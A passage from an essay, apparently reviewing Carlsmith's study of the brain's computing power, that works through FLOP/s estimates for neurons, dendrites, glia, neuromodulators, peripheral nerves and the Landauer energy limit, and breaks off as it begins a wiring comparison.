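4. For 1e11 neurons, the total is 2e21 FLOP/s, or two zettaflops.

The last step treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, although most are small granule cells. If only the cortex's neurons, about 16 billion, were as complicated as the simulated cell, the total would be 3e20.

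In most milliseconds, most of the 1,278 inputs are silent, so a program that skipped them would avoid nearly all the work of the first layer. But the units in the other six layers can be active at every step, whether or not a spike has just arrived. For each neuron, those layers require 3.4 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, which is 7e20 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons.

A better network saves far more computation. The original researchers had warned that a much smaller network might do the same job, and *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes one, built from memory units that fade at different speeds. It reached an AUC of about 0.992 on the same data. One version with only 8,104 adjustable parameters also predicted the cell's behaviour accurately, compared with about 9 million parameters in the seven-layer network, by Carlsmith's count. If each parameter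 takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the small version needs 1.6e7 FLOP/s for one cell and 1.6e18 FLOP/s for 1e11 cells. The cortex alone would need 2.6e17 FLOP/s.

Both studies imitated the same neuron, but the estimated computation required fell about a thousandfold in two years. Part of the reduction came from grouping adjacent inputs, which in this dataset usually belong to the same dendritic branch. The seven-layer network had to learn that arrangement from the data. The two-zettaflop figure is therefore an upper limit on the computation needed to imitate this simulated cell, and later work has lowered that limit to about an exaflop.

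### Predicting a cell and matching its abilities

Even the smallest network that could predict a neuron's behavior might be able to do things that the neuron can't. Carlsmith compares this to a supercomputer forecasting a hurricane, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic that nobody could use the hurricane to do.

Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a direct test: teaching a single pyramidal neuron a task that normally takes a network of this size, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates. Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that one neuron could do it. Beniaguev's thesis describes a first attempt at a much easier task, making the simulated cell compute XOR, which means firing when exactly one of two inputs is active. A computer does this in one elementary step. Beniaguev used the trained network to work out where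 to place the synapses, but reports technical difficulties.

Researchers know what the complicated machinery in some neurons is for. One locust neuron, for example, helps the insect jump out of the way when an object rushes towards it. The neuron's dendrites and cell body appear to compute logarithms, a multiplication and an addition. Simulating all the ion channels that do this would take a great deal of computation, but a program could calculate just the result in a few steps.

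### How much dendrites can add

Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the study, proposed a general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. In many models, a dendritic branch adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear operation, such as a threshold, to the sum. The branches form a tree that merges toward the cell body, so there are no more places where inputs can combine than there are inputs. A seven-layer network has no such limit, because each unit can receive signals from every unit in the layer below.

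Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. He allows 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear operation:

- **Without dendrites**, the cell adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear operation, which takes 1,010 FLOP.
- **With ten dendritic branches**, each branch adds 100 inputs and applies a nonlinear operation, for 110 FLOP. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final operation, for another 20. The total is 1,120 FLOP.

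The branches let the cell compute more interesting functions with 11 per cent more work. Even if every input had its own nonlinear operation, the work would increase only about elevenfold.

The argument assumes that the program handles all 1,000 inputs each time it updates the cell. But at one spike per second per synapse, only one input arrives per millisecond on average. A program that handles only arriving inputs and leaves out dendrites needs 11 FLOP per millisecond, 1 for the input and 10 for the cell body. Adding 100 branches takes another 1,100 FLOP if the program must update all of them every millisecond, which raises the total about a hundredfold.

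That is a large increase from a low base. At 1,111 FLOP per millisecond each, 1e11 neurons need 1.1e17 FLOP/s, about the same as with the Hodgkin-Huxley model. To reach 1e18 FLOP/s, each neuron would need around 1,000 branches that the program had to update every millisecond. The program might not need to update a branch until new input arrives, which would reduce the total.

Many models of dendrites use far fewer than 100 branches. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variance in a simulated pyramidal cell's responses, compared with 82 per cent for a single layer. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted a simulated cell's voltage with over 90 per cent accuracy using a single nonlinear operation for the whole dendritic tree. Both tasks were easier than predicting each spike to the millisecond, and researchers disagree about how often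 the brain depends on such exact timing.

Other evidence suggests that dendrites do more than the simple tree captures. One group recorded from dendrites in living animals and found that they produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendritic ones probably do something useful. Some spikes also travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites, which the simple tree leaves out. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, doubted that small layered networks capture everything dendrites do.

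*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) shows how a simple model can succeed even when the cell's computation is not simple. The example is an imaginary neuron with two branches, each with three inputs. It has a 6 per cent chance of firing, which rises by 40 percentage points for each branch whose three inputs are all active. A model that considers each input separately captures only 55 per cent of the information the inputs carry about the output. If an observer sees just one summary signal at the cell body, the same kind of model captures 98.9 per cent of the information in that signal. The model does better only because the summary has already discarded most of what the model could not capture.

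A model that works well on recordings of whole cells might fail if it had to start from the inputs at individual synapses. Researchers can test this in simulated neurons, where they control every input. In 2020, Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that nobody could yet reliably measure how a real neuron turns a given pattern of synaptic inputs into spikes.

### Human neurons

Most of these experiments used rodent cells or models of them, and human neurons appear to be more complicated. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews models based on human tissue removed during surgery for epilepsy or tumours. In these models, a human pyramidal cell from the upper layers of the cortex can produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, while a rat's can produce 14. When researchers trained networks of the same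 size to imitate both cells, the networks always predicted the human cell less accurately.

Some dendrites in human cells also respond to either of two inputs alone but much less to both together, so a single branch can compute something like XOR. This requires a different nonlinear operation from the usual threshold, but not necessarily more computation.

These differences seem too small to change the estimate by orders of magnitude. If a program treats the 25 places where NMDA spikes can arise as branches and updates each one every millisecond, it needs 286 FLOP per millisecond for the cell on Carlsmith's scale. For 1e11 neurons, that is 2.9e16 FLOP/s, or 3 per cent of an exaflop. The number of useful branches could be higher, since the 25 includes only NMDA spikes that can occur independently.

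Shapira and colleagues report that human cells can also track faster inputs, ones that fluctuate 400 to 600 times a second, compared with 100 to 200 for rat cells. A model needs at least two steps for each fluctuation, so the 10-millisecond steps of a model like the threshold unit in the table are too long to reproduce this, and one-millisecond steps would be barely short enough.

The shape of the dendrites also affects which cells connect. *Of mice and men* reports computer reconstructions of the upper cortical layers in mice and humans. The human networks were more complex, even though human pyramidal cells are more thinly spread. The study attributes this complexity partly to the denser dendrites around the human cell bodies. More complex networks may make the cortex more capable without adding any operations per neuron. A count of synaptic events already includes the extra connections,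 but it doesn't measure how useful their arrangement is.

### Other routes to exaflops and zettaflops

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate the brain's computing power at 86 petaflops to 6.24 exaflops. They propose that neurons work in small groups, called neural spheres, which store information as repeating patterns of spikes. They simulated groups of five and ten neurons and then extended the idea to the whole brain.

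Their range comes from two methods. In the first, they count each spike as 1,000 to 10,000 floating-point operations, roughly one per synapse, and assume that all 86 billion neurons fire at their physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. This gives 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s. Lennie's energy budget rules out such rates. With Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same method gives 8.6e12 to 8.6e14 FLOP/s, which is close to the ordinary count of synaptic events.

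The second method produces the 6.24 exaflops. It starts from the 7.5e18 bytes that the brain could store and assumes that the brain goes through all of them every 50 milliseconds. Each operation uses three 64-bit numbers, two for the input and one for the result. The storage figure depends on how finely neurons can distinguish moments in time. Ma and Guo use the Planck time, 5.4e-44 seconds, which they call the physical limit, but random noise in ion channels can shift real spikes by milliseconds. Ma and Guo also give a more cautious storage estimate of 8.24e15 bytes. The same formula then gives 7 petaflops, although that storage estimate also assumes the Planck time.

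Ma and Guo support the higher figure by calculating that 6.24 exaflops would need at least 2.37 watts under the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. They estimate that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication. The higher figure is therefore consistent with this limit, but so is every lower estimate.

Several other authors have arrived at about a zettaflop. Carlsmith lists a 2015 estimate by Dettmers of 1e21 FLOP/s, which treats each neuron as a small convolutional network and attributes most of the brain's computation to the cerebellum. Thagard reached 1e21 calculations per second in 2002 by counting proteins as processors. Tuszynski reached 1e21 in 2006 from microtubules, the protein tubes that help give a cell its shape. These figures are close to the two zettaflops from the Beniaguev network, but they don't confirm that figure or one another, because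 each counts different events.

In 2005, Kurzweil gave an upper estimate of 1e19. He kept his rate of 200 per second but allowed 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to cover interactions in the dendrites. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the estimate would fall to between 1e16 and 1e17.

### What a brain simulation costs

Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain vary even more widely. Sandberg and Bostrom's exaflop figure is one of a series of estimates for simulations at different levels of detail. The table shows it with some of the others, as Carlsmith reports them.

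| What the simulation represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 1e18 |
| The cell's chemistry (metabolome) | 1e25 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

Participants in the brain emulation workshop found levels from individual spikes to the cell's chemistry most plausible, a range that spans seven orders of magnitude. People who attend such a workshop may not be typical of neuroscientists.

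The exaflop estimates from Markram and from the IBM team led by Ananthanarayanan also describe the computer that a particular simulation would need. Izhikevich similarly estimated a need for a million processors running at 384 gigahertz, or about 4e17 clock cycles per second in total. Such figures are useful for planning a simulation, but the neuroscientist Eve Marder pointed out to Carlsmith that they depend on the programming language, the method of solving the equations and the length of the time step. Izhikevich also lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store every synaptic weight in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

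A detailed simulation also reproduces features that the brain's tasks may not require. For example, about 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different channel and synapse settings could produce nearly the same rhythm. A program could therefore produce the rhythm without copying one animal's settings exactly. But some of the detail matters because it helps the circuit change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which Marder said most models can't do.

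Something other than computing power limits simulations of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons, and running the Hodgkin-Huxley model for all of them would take less than 1e9 FLOP/s, far less than a single AI chip provides. Yet in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does.

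## Adding glia and the nerves outside the brain

The estimates so far cover only neurons, and only those in the brain. According to the second premise of the argument, the brain's other cells and the nerves in the rest of the body add to the total. A rough formula for any such addition is:

added FLOP/s = separate units × changes per second × FLOP per change

A chemical that spreads through a patch of tissue and affects a thousand cells equally counts as one unit, because a program can calculate its level once and apply it to all of them. So Carlsmith looks at how precisely each mechanism targets individual cells, as well as how fast and how common it is.

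The formula only applies to mechanisms that take part in the brain's tasks. Removing something to see what goes wrong can be a misleading test of this, because it may only keep the brain running. Thought stops within seconds if blood stops reaching the brain, just as a computer stops when someone unplugs it, even though the plug does no processing. A better experiment blocks a cell's signals while leaving the cell healthy.

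Dario Amodei stressed to Carlsmith that a mechanism may be essential to a task without adding much to a compute estimate that already covers ordinary signalling and learning.

### How many glia there are

For half a century, neuroscientists believed that the brain had about 100 billion neurons and a trillion glia, or ten glia for every neuron. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, found that the evidence from microscopes had always supported a ratio of about one to one, with 40 to 130 billion glia.

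A newer method gave a similar result. Researchers break brain tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that contain a protein typical of neurons, and count a sample. Azevedo and colleagues used this method to get their figure of 86 billion neurons. They also found an average of 84.6 billion non-neuronal cells in the four men's brains they examined.

If each glial cell did as much computation as a neuron, the old ratio of ten glia to one neuron would raise the brain's total elevenfold, but the corrected ratio of one to one would only double it.

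The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from only four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that this sample is compatible with an average from 73 to 99 billion, and notes that a second study, of five elderly women, found only 62 to 72 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure. All these numbers are within a third of 86 billion, a difference that hardly matters when other inputs vary by factors of ten or more.

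Some non-neuronal cells belong to blood vessels and are not glia. Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, individually identified more than 13,000 cells in the temporal cortex of three people. They found 1.5 glia and about 0.8 blood vessel cells per neuron, compared with only 0.4 glia per neuron in a part of the mouse cortex that handles touch.

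Extra glia may not have made humans more intelligent. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues warn against drawing evolutionary conclusions from their comparison, which involves two different regions of cortex. The review *Human astrocytes* notes that elephants and whales also have a high proportion of glia. Some researchers think the extra glia in human brains only provide the additional metabolic support that the neurons need.

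Most glia do jobs that involve little obvious computation. *The ubiquitin proteasome system in glia and its role in neurodegenerative diseases* reports that glia in men's brains are 75.6 per cent oligodendrocytes, which wrap axons in insulation, 17.3 per cent astrocytes, and 6.5 per cent microglia, which are immune cells. Other estimates put astrocytes at 20 to 40 per cent. If all 85 billion non-neuronal cells were glia, these percentages would imply 15 to 34 billion astrocytes.

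Astrocytes are the best candidates for computation among glia, but not the only ones. The cells that develop into oligodendrocytes can receive synapses from neurons and produce spikes, but they make up only 2 to 3 per cent of cells in grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's synapses.

### How an astrocyte affects a synapse

Astrocytes are star-shaped cells with many fine branches, which wrap around synapses and blood vessels. They do not normally fire spikes. Instead, they signal mainly through changes in their internal calcium:

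1. A neuron releases a transmitter, and some of it reaches receptors on a nearby branch of an astrocyte.
2. The receptors start a chemical reaction that raises the calcium concentration inside the branch.
3. The calcium signal may stay in that branch, spread through the whole cell, or pass to neighbouring astrocytes as a wave.
4. The astrocyte releases chemicals of its own, or changes how much transmitter and potassium remain in the space around the neurons.
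5. These changes make synapses stronger or weaker, or make neurons more or less likely to fire.

The fastest local glial calcium responses that Carlsmith cites begin about 120 milliseconds after the neural activity that causes them, and whole-cell responses can last tens of seconds. A synapse acts on the receiving neuron within a few milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that a simulation could use coarser time steps for glial calcium because it changes so slowly. AI Impacts quotes this remark and infers that glia do not have a very large computational role.

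How much astrocytes add depends on more than their speed, because each one touches many synapses. Carlsmith cites an estimate of two million per human astrocyte, which is far too high as an average. Astrocytes occupy territories that barely overlap, so most synapses belong to only one of them. With 15 billion astrocytes, two million synapses each would make 3e16 synapses, at least thirty times the highest usual count for the whole brain. Dividing 3e14 synapses among 15 billion astrocytes gives 20,000 each.

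### Zebrafish that stop trying

Some of the best evidence that glia take part in computation comes from zebrafish larvae. In 2019, Mu and colleagues reported that astrocyte-like cells accumulate evidence that a fish's actions are having no effect, then make the fish stop trying. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out much of the chemistry behind this response.

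Chen and colleagues held larvae in gel with their tails free and projected moving stripes beneath them, which makes larvae swim. In one condition, the stripes shifted with each swim as if the fish had moved forward. In the other, swimming did not affect the stripes, and the larvae struggled harder for a while, gave up, and stayed still for tens of seconds.

Neurons that release norepinephrine, a chemical that heightens arousal, caused both the struggling and the stopping. When a drug blocked the receptors through which norepinephrine raises calcium in the glia, the larvae still struggled but were less likely to stop. The glia therefore seemed to be responsible only for the stopping.

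The drug could also have affected other cells, so the researchers bred fish with an extra calcium pump only in these glia. The pump reduced the calcium signal, and the fish stayed still for less time. They otherwise behaved like their siblings, and their glia still produced small local calcium signals, so the pump probably did not change their behaviour by making the fish or the glia unhealthy.

The glia signal by releasing ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. Enzymes outside the cells turn it into adenosine, which activates neurons that suppress swimming. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, made the larvae give up less but did not change how likely they were to struggle.

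This is good evidence that glia can control behaviour, but poor evidence that they do much arithmetic. A program could imitate the process with a running total that rises with each failed swim, slowly decays, and stops the fish when it passes a threshold. At ten FLOP per update and ten updates a second, that takes 100 FLOP/s, the same as the simple threshold model of a single neuron. Even if every one of these glial cells kept its own total, each would need only that much computation.

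Other experiments suggest that other animals have similar mechanisms. *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* reports that norepinephrine still changed synapses after researchers deleted its receptor from neurons, but not after they silenced the astrocytes. The astrocytes again acted through ATP and adenosine. According to the study, fly larvae have a closely related pathway. *Calcium dynamics in habenular astrocytes regulate active coping within behavioral transitions* reports that disrupting calcium signals in the astrocytes of one small brain region made mice struggle for longer.

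Glia also help the body adjust to its surroundings. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* describes slow and fast calcium signals in the glia of oxygen-deprived zebrafish. Both became much weaker after researchers used a laser to destroy a group of neurons that release norepinephrine. Stimulating those neurons for a minute changed swimming and breathing much as a lack of oxygen did.

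In all these cases, glia change the general state of a circuit over seconds or longer. None of the experiments shows astrocytes doing detailed calculations at individual synapses, which they would need to do to raise the estimate much.

### Mice with human glia

Human astrocytes are about three times as wide as those of rodents and have ten times as many main branches. To test whether the difference matters, Han and colleagues injected cells that develop into human glia into the brains of newborn mice with weakened immune systems. As the mice grew up, human cells made up a large proportion of their glia, but their neurons were still their own. The human astrocytes kept their size and shape, connected to the mouse astrocytes, and passed on calcium signals three times as fast as the mouse cells did.

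The mice did better than ordinary mice at solving a maze, remembering where objects had been, and learning to fear a sound or place that the researchers had paired with a shock. Their synapses also strengthened more after repeated stimulation. Mice that received glial cells from other mice showed no such improvement, so the injection itself was not the cause.

According to Spitzer and colleagues' (2013) commentary on the experiment, the human cells appear to have done this by releasing TNF alpha, a signalling protein that led neurons to put more receptors in their membranes, so that each spike had a larger effect. A simulation would represent this with larger synaptic weights and perhaps a higher learning rate, neither of which takes extra operations per spike.

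Later work gives another reason to be cautious about treating such results as a gain in computing power. *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* reports a similar transplant of glia carrying a mutation linked to Alzheimer's disease. The mutation was associated with better spatial learning, especially in males. A mutation that contributes to dementia seems unlikely to have given the cells more computing power, and the paper describes such transplants as complex and hard to interpret.

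### Two estimates for astrocytes

Sharma writes that adding dendrites, and then the slower effects of neuromodulators and glia, raises estimates of the brain's processing by orders of magnitude. Whether glia add that much depends on whether the estimate counts by astrocyte or by synapse. Both estimates below assume 3e14 synapses, each receiving 0.3 spikes per second, as does the middle estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for synaptic events.

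Suppose a program models one slow process in each of 3e10 astrocytes and updates it ten times a second, using 100 FLOP each time. That takes 3e13 FLOP/s. The program also has to add each arriving spike to the nearest astrocyte's total and adjust the spike's effect according to that astrocyte's state. At two FLOP for each of 1e14 synaptic events per second, this takes another 2e14 FLOP/s. Altogether, astrocytes add about a quarter to the middle estimate.

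**A separate process at every synapse.** The branch around each synapse might have its own calcium level, which affects only that synapse. If each level fades between spikes, the program can update it when the next spike arrives. At ten FLOP per spike, this takes 1e15 FLOP/s, which doubles the middle estimate. But if calcium keeps flowing between neighbouring branches, the program has to update all of them at regular intervals. At ten updates a second and ten FLOP per update, 3e14 branches take 3e16 FLOP/s, thirty times the middle estimate.

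So glia matter if they do something different at every synapse and the program cannot skip the time between spikes. Even then, the total is about 3 per cent of an exaflop. Exceeding an exaflop would require updating each branch about every three milliseconds, which seems unnecessary for a process whose fastest known responses take over 100 milliseconds to begin.

Energy use also counts against the higher figure. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, and that neurons account for 96 per cent of the energy used in the cortex's grey matter. If glia did thirty times as much computation as neurons on the remaining 4 per cent, they would have to be about 700 times as energy-efficient, and it would be strange for the brain to use so much energy on neurons. The argument is loose, because processes that use little energy can still take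 many operations to simulate.

Experts differ on how important glia are. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, considers them very important for understanding disease but not for computing. Carlsmith thinks the evidence that they play some role in information processing is fairly strong, but doubts that this role would require substantially more FLOP/s than neurons do.

### Memories stored in astrocytes

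In one theory, astrocytes have a much larger role. In *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory* (2025), Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov describe a mathematical model in which an astrocyte has a branch at every synapse and calcium moves between the branches. The strengths of the connections between branches can store memories, in addition to those stored in the synapses. Larger networks in this model store more memories for each of their parts, whereas in earlier models of this type that respected biological limits, the number of memories per neuron stayed the same as the network grew.

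The model gets this capacity by allowing connections between any two branches of the cell. An astrocyte with 20,000 synapses has 4e8 ordered pairs of branches, so 1.5e10 astrocytes have 6e18 pairs. At two FLOP per pair and ten updates a second, simulating all these connections would take 1.2e20 FLOP/s, or 120 exaflops.

If calcium passes only between adjacent branches, and each branch has ten neighbours, the same calculation gives a far lower figure of 6e16 FLOP/s. This seems more realistic for calcium that diffuses through a cell, since signals between distant branches would have to pass through everything in between. For the higher figure, each astrocyte would also need some way to set 4e8 connection strengths separately.

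The theory shows only that astrocytes could store memories in this way. An experiment could test whether they do by changing the flow of calcium between an astrocyte's branches, without affecting the synapses, and seeing whether an animal loses particular memories. If astrocytes do store memories this way, the brain's memory is larger than a count of synapses suggests. The extra memory would not necessarily require faster computation, since a system can hold many memories while using only a few at a time.

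### Neuromodulators and gap junctions

Neurons also release neuromodulators, chemicals such as norepinephrine that spread beyond the synapse and change how whole groups of cells behave. Some neuromodulators are neuropeptides, larger molecules that can last for minutes and reach cells hundreds of micrometres away. Neurons release neuropeptides sparingly, and Carlsmith cites a review suggesting that it may take about 400 spikes for one nerve ending to release a single packet.

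Because these signals are slow and spread widely, a program could track them on a coarse grid. The brain's volume is about 1.25 million cubic millimetres, which is 1.25e9 cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide. Following 100 chemicals in every cube, with ten updates a second and ten FLOP per update, takes about 1.3e13 FLOP/s. Adjusting each of 1e11 neurons for all 100 chemicals once a second, at two FLOP per chemical, takes another 2e13 FLOP/s. Together, the two calculations add about 3 per cent to the middle estimate.

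Gap junctions are channels that connect two cells directly, so current flows between them without a transmitter. Carlsmith is less certain about these, because the current flows all the time. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models, told him that a program could treat a gap junction as a synapse that updates at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that is 1,000 updates a second, compared with one or fewer for an ordinary synapse.

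Gap junctions are much rarer than ordinary synapses, though Carlsmith gives no count. If there were one for every 1,000 synapses, the brain would have 3e11 of them, and at three FLOP per update they would take 9e14 FLOP/s. That would nearly double the middle estimate. The calculation at each junction is simple, since the current is roughly proportional to the voltage difference between the two cells. Some researchers think gap junctions mainly synchronize groups of neurons, which would not require much computation.

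Carlsmith considers two weaker candidates. The electric fields around active neurons change the voltage of nearby cells by less than half a millivolt, but a neuron needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire. Blood flow responds to brain activity within hundreds of milliseconds and might influence neurons, though only in groups of thousands.

### Neurons outside the brain

The peripheral nervous system consists of the nerves and nerve cells outside the brain and spinal cord. The retina grows out of the brain in the embryo, and anatomists class it, like the spinal cord, as part of the central nervous system rather than the peripheral. Some researchers estimate the whole brain's computation by extrapolating from the retina. The count of 86 billion neurons excludes the spinal cord, which would add only about 200 million.

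The largest group of peripheral neurons is in the wall of the gut. Common estimates range from 100 million to 600 million, or 0.1 to 0.7 per cent of the number in the brain. The other peripheral neurons mostly sit in clusters called ganglia:

- **Sensory ganglia** contain the cells that carry touch, pain, temperature and the position of the limbs. There are 31 pairs beside the spinal cord. At a generous 50,000 cells each, they hold about 3 million neurons. The ganglia for the face and inner ear add a few hundred thousand at most.
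- **Autonomic ganglia** control the heart, glands, blood vessels and other organs. The largest, at the top of the neck, has about a million neurons on each side. All of them together probably have fewer than 10 million.

If each peripheral neuron does as much computation as the average brain neuron, peripheral neurons add less than 1 per cent to the total. For gut neurons to double the total, each would have to do as much computation as 140 brain neurons. The gut's network has fewer neurons than the brains of many small mammals, and those neurons mainly control muscle, the release of fluids and local blood flow. The network is sometimes called a second brain because it can work by itself. An isolated piece of intestine in a dish will still push its contents along.

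Removing part of this system affects health much more than intelligence. After surgeons remove the whole colon, with its millions of neurons, a patient may have trouble absorbing water but can still reason and speak. The gut influences appetite and mood, partly through the vagus nerve, which has roughly 100,000 fibres on each side. Even if each fibre carried ten spikes a second, the two nerves together would carry 2 million spikes a second, compared with 9 billion or more in the brain.

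### What the rest of the body contributes

The body may matter to intelligence in ways that have little to do with how many neurons it contains. The senses provide the data from which the brain learns, and people also learn by acting. A child who drops a cup learns something about cups that would be harder to learn by watching. A machine with as much computing power as a brain but no source of such information might learn much less, because it would lack data that more FLOP/s alone would not supply.

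The body's mechanics also save the brain some of the work of controlling movement. Tendons store energy like springs, and muscles resist a sudden stretch before any nerve signal can reach them. Engineers have built two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope without a motor or computer, because the lengths and weights of their legs keep them in a steady rhythm.

As in Carlsmith's example of the hurricane, such a leg cannot do the arithmetic needed to simulate it, so an estimate of the brain's capacity should not include that arithmetic. Engineers can give a machine legs if it needs to walk, but a machine that only needs to prove theorems or write may not need them.

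### How far each addition moves the total

The table compares each addition with the middle estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s.

| Addition | Added FLOP/s | New total |
|---|---|---|
| One slow process in each astrocyte | 2.3e14 | 1.2e15 |
| A process at every synapse, updated when a spike arrives | 1e15 | 2e15 |
| A process at every synapse, updated ten times a second | 3e16 | 3.1e16 |
| Neuromodulators | 3e13 | 1.03e15 |
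| Gap junctions, one for every 1,000 synapses | 9e14 | 1.9e15 |
| Peripheral neurons | 7e12 | 1.007e15 |

The first three rows are alternatives. Adding the highest of them to the other three rows gives 3.2e16 FLOP/s, still about a thirtieth of an exaflop.

If the estimate for neurons is already 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, glia make less of a difference. With 1e15 synapses, ten updates a second and ten FLOP per update, the largest estimate in the table also rises to 1e17 FLOP/s, which brings the total to 2e17 FLOP/s.

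The second premise is therefore correct that glia and peripheral nerves add some computation, but the nerves add almost none and the glia probably add no more than the neurons already perform. Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that glia might double the computation required, but that this hardly matters when the estimate could already be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

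## Checking the total against energy and wiring

The total comes from counting synapses, neurons and glia. The brain's energy supply provides a separate check, because physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information and the brain runs on only about 20 watts. The brain's wiring provides another check, because engineers measure how fast computers move data as well as how fast they calculate.

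### The least energy a bit can cost

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. The argument has four steps:

1. One bit of memory can be in either of two physical states. Erasing it means putting it into a standard state, say 0, whatever it held before.
2. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same one. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore survive somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms.
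3. This raises the entropy of the surroundings, a measure of how many states they might be in, by at least k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is 0.693.
4. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

Body temperature is 310 kelvin, so the minimum energy to erase a bit is 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693, or 2.97e-21 joules. At 20 joules a second, the brain can erase at most 6.7e21 bits per second.

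*Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives a ceiling of 1.6e22 because it uses 1.3e-21 joules per bit. The formula gives that energy with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, so the paper probably used the wrong logarithm. The two ceilings differ by a factor of only 2.3.

A FLOP requires erasing more than one bit. Suppose a machine adds two 8-bit numbers, keeps the 8-bit sum and discards the inputs. It has gone from sixteen bits to eight, so it has erased at least eight. At eight bits per addition, the brain could do at most 8e20 additions per second, a little under a zettaflop. Ordinary circuits erase far more, because they use chains of simple logic gates, most of which take in two bits and put out one. An 8-bit multiplier contains a few hundred gates. If each operation erased 300 bits, the limit would fall to 2e19 FLOP/s.

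The ceiling applies only to erasures. A computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards would erase nothing, and its reversible operations would have no physical minimum energy. Sandberg points out that correcting errors would still use energy, and that reversible computing saves a lot of energy only in very slow, cold machines. The brain is warm, and its nerves do not seem to work reversibly. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), notes made for Carlsmith's study, the physicist Jess Riedel observes that the nerves that make a leg kick work irreversibly and use far more energy than the signal requires.

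Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than this kind of limit allows, though he does not consider the argument conclusive. One gap is that a simulation can use more arithmetic than the thing it simulates, as in the hurricane example. The two zettaflops estimated from the Beniaguev network exceed the limit for 8-bit additions, so a brain that erases bits as it computes can't be doing all that arithmetic itself.

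### How far below the ceiling the brain is

The physicist Jared Kaplan compared this method to capping the number of fraudulent votes in a US election at the population of the world, according to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with him. The limit is valid but does little to narrow down the real number. Kaplan still found it useful as a reply to the view that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes. David Wolpert, another physicist, expected estimates based on the limit to be much too high, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. But he said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that anyone who believes the brain needs much more than 1e22 FLOP/s has to answer the argument.

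The energy used by real synapses shows how large the gap is. Sandberg reports a calculation by Karlheinz Meier, a physicist who built brain-like hardware, in which one synaptic transmission takes about 1e-14 joules. That is enough energy to erase more than three million bits at the Landauer limit. If the brain used all of its 20 watts for synaptic transmission, it could support 2e15 transmissions per second, twice the top of the range from counting synapses and spikes. An exaflop would then require 500 FLOP per transmission.

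Sandberg also estimates how much information the brain's activity destroys. Networks of neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences in their state grow until the past can't be recovered from the present. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf found that a simple model of such a network lost about one bit per spike. If 1e11 neurons each fire once a second, the brain loses 1e11 bits per second, and erasing them takes at least 3e-10 watts. The brain uses nearly 11 orders of magnitude more. This estimate is only a lower limit from a simple model, and Sandberg calls it very weak. Still, two reasonable ways of counting the brain's erasures can differ by a factor of 67 billion.

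Sandberg instead concludes that synapses are fairly efficient computers, based on a comparison with the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Running the model for every synapse would take 1.2e6 FLOP/s each. The ceiling of 1.6e22 erasures per second allows each of 8e14 synapses 2e7 per second, or only about 17 erasures for each FLOP. But Sandberg's conclusion would follow only if a synapse performed all the arithmetic needed to model it, and there is no reason to think it does.

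### Comparing the brain's wiring with a computer's

Large computers often spend more time and energy moving data than calculating with it. Engineers use the Graph500 benchmark to test how well a computer moves data. The computer searches a huge random network by following the links, or edges, between its points, and its score is the number of edges it follows per second, called traversed edges per second (TEPS).

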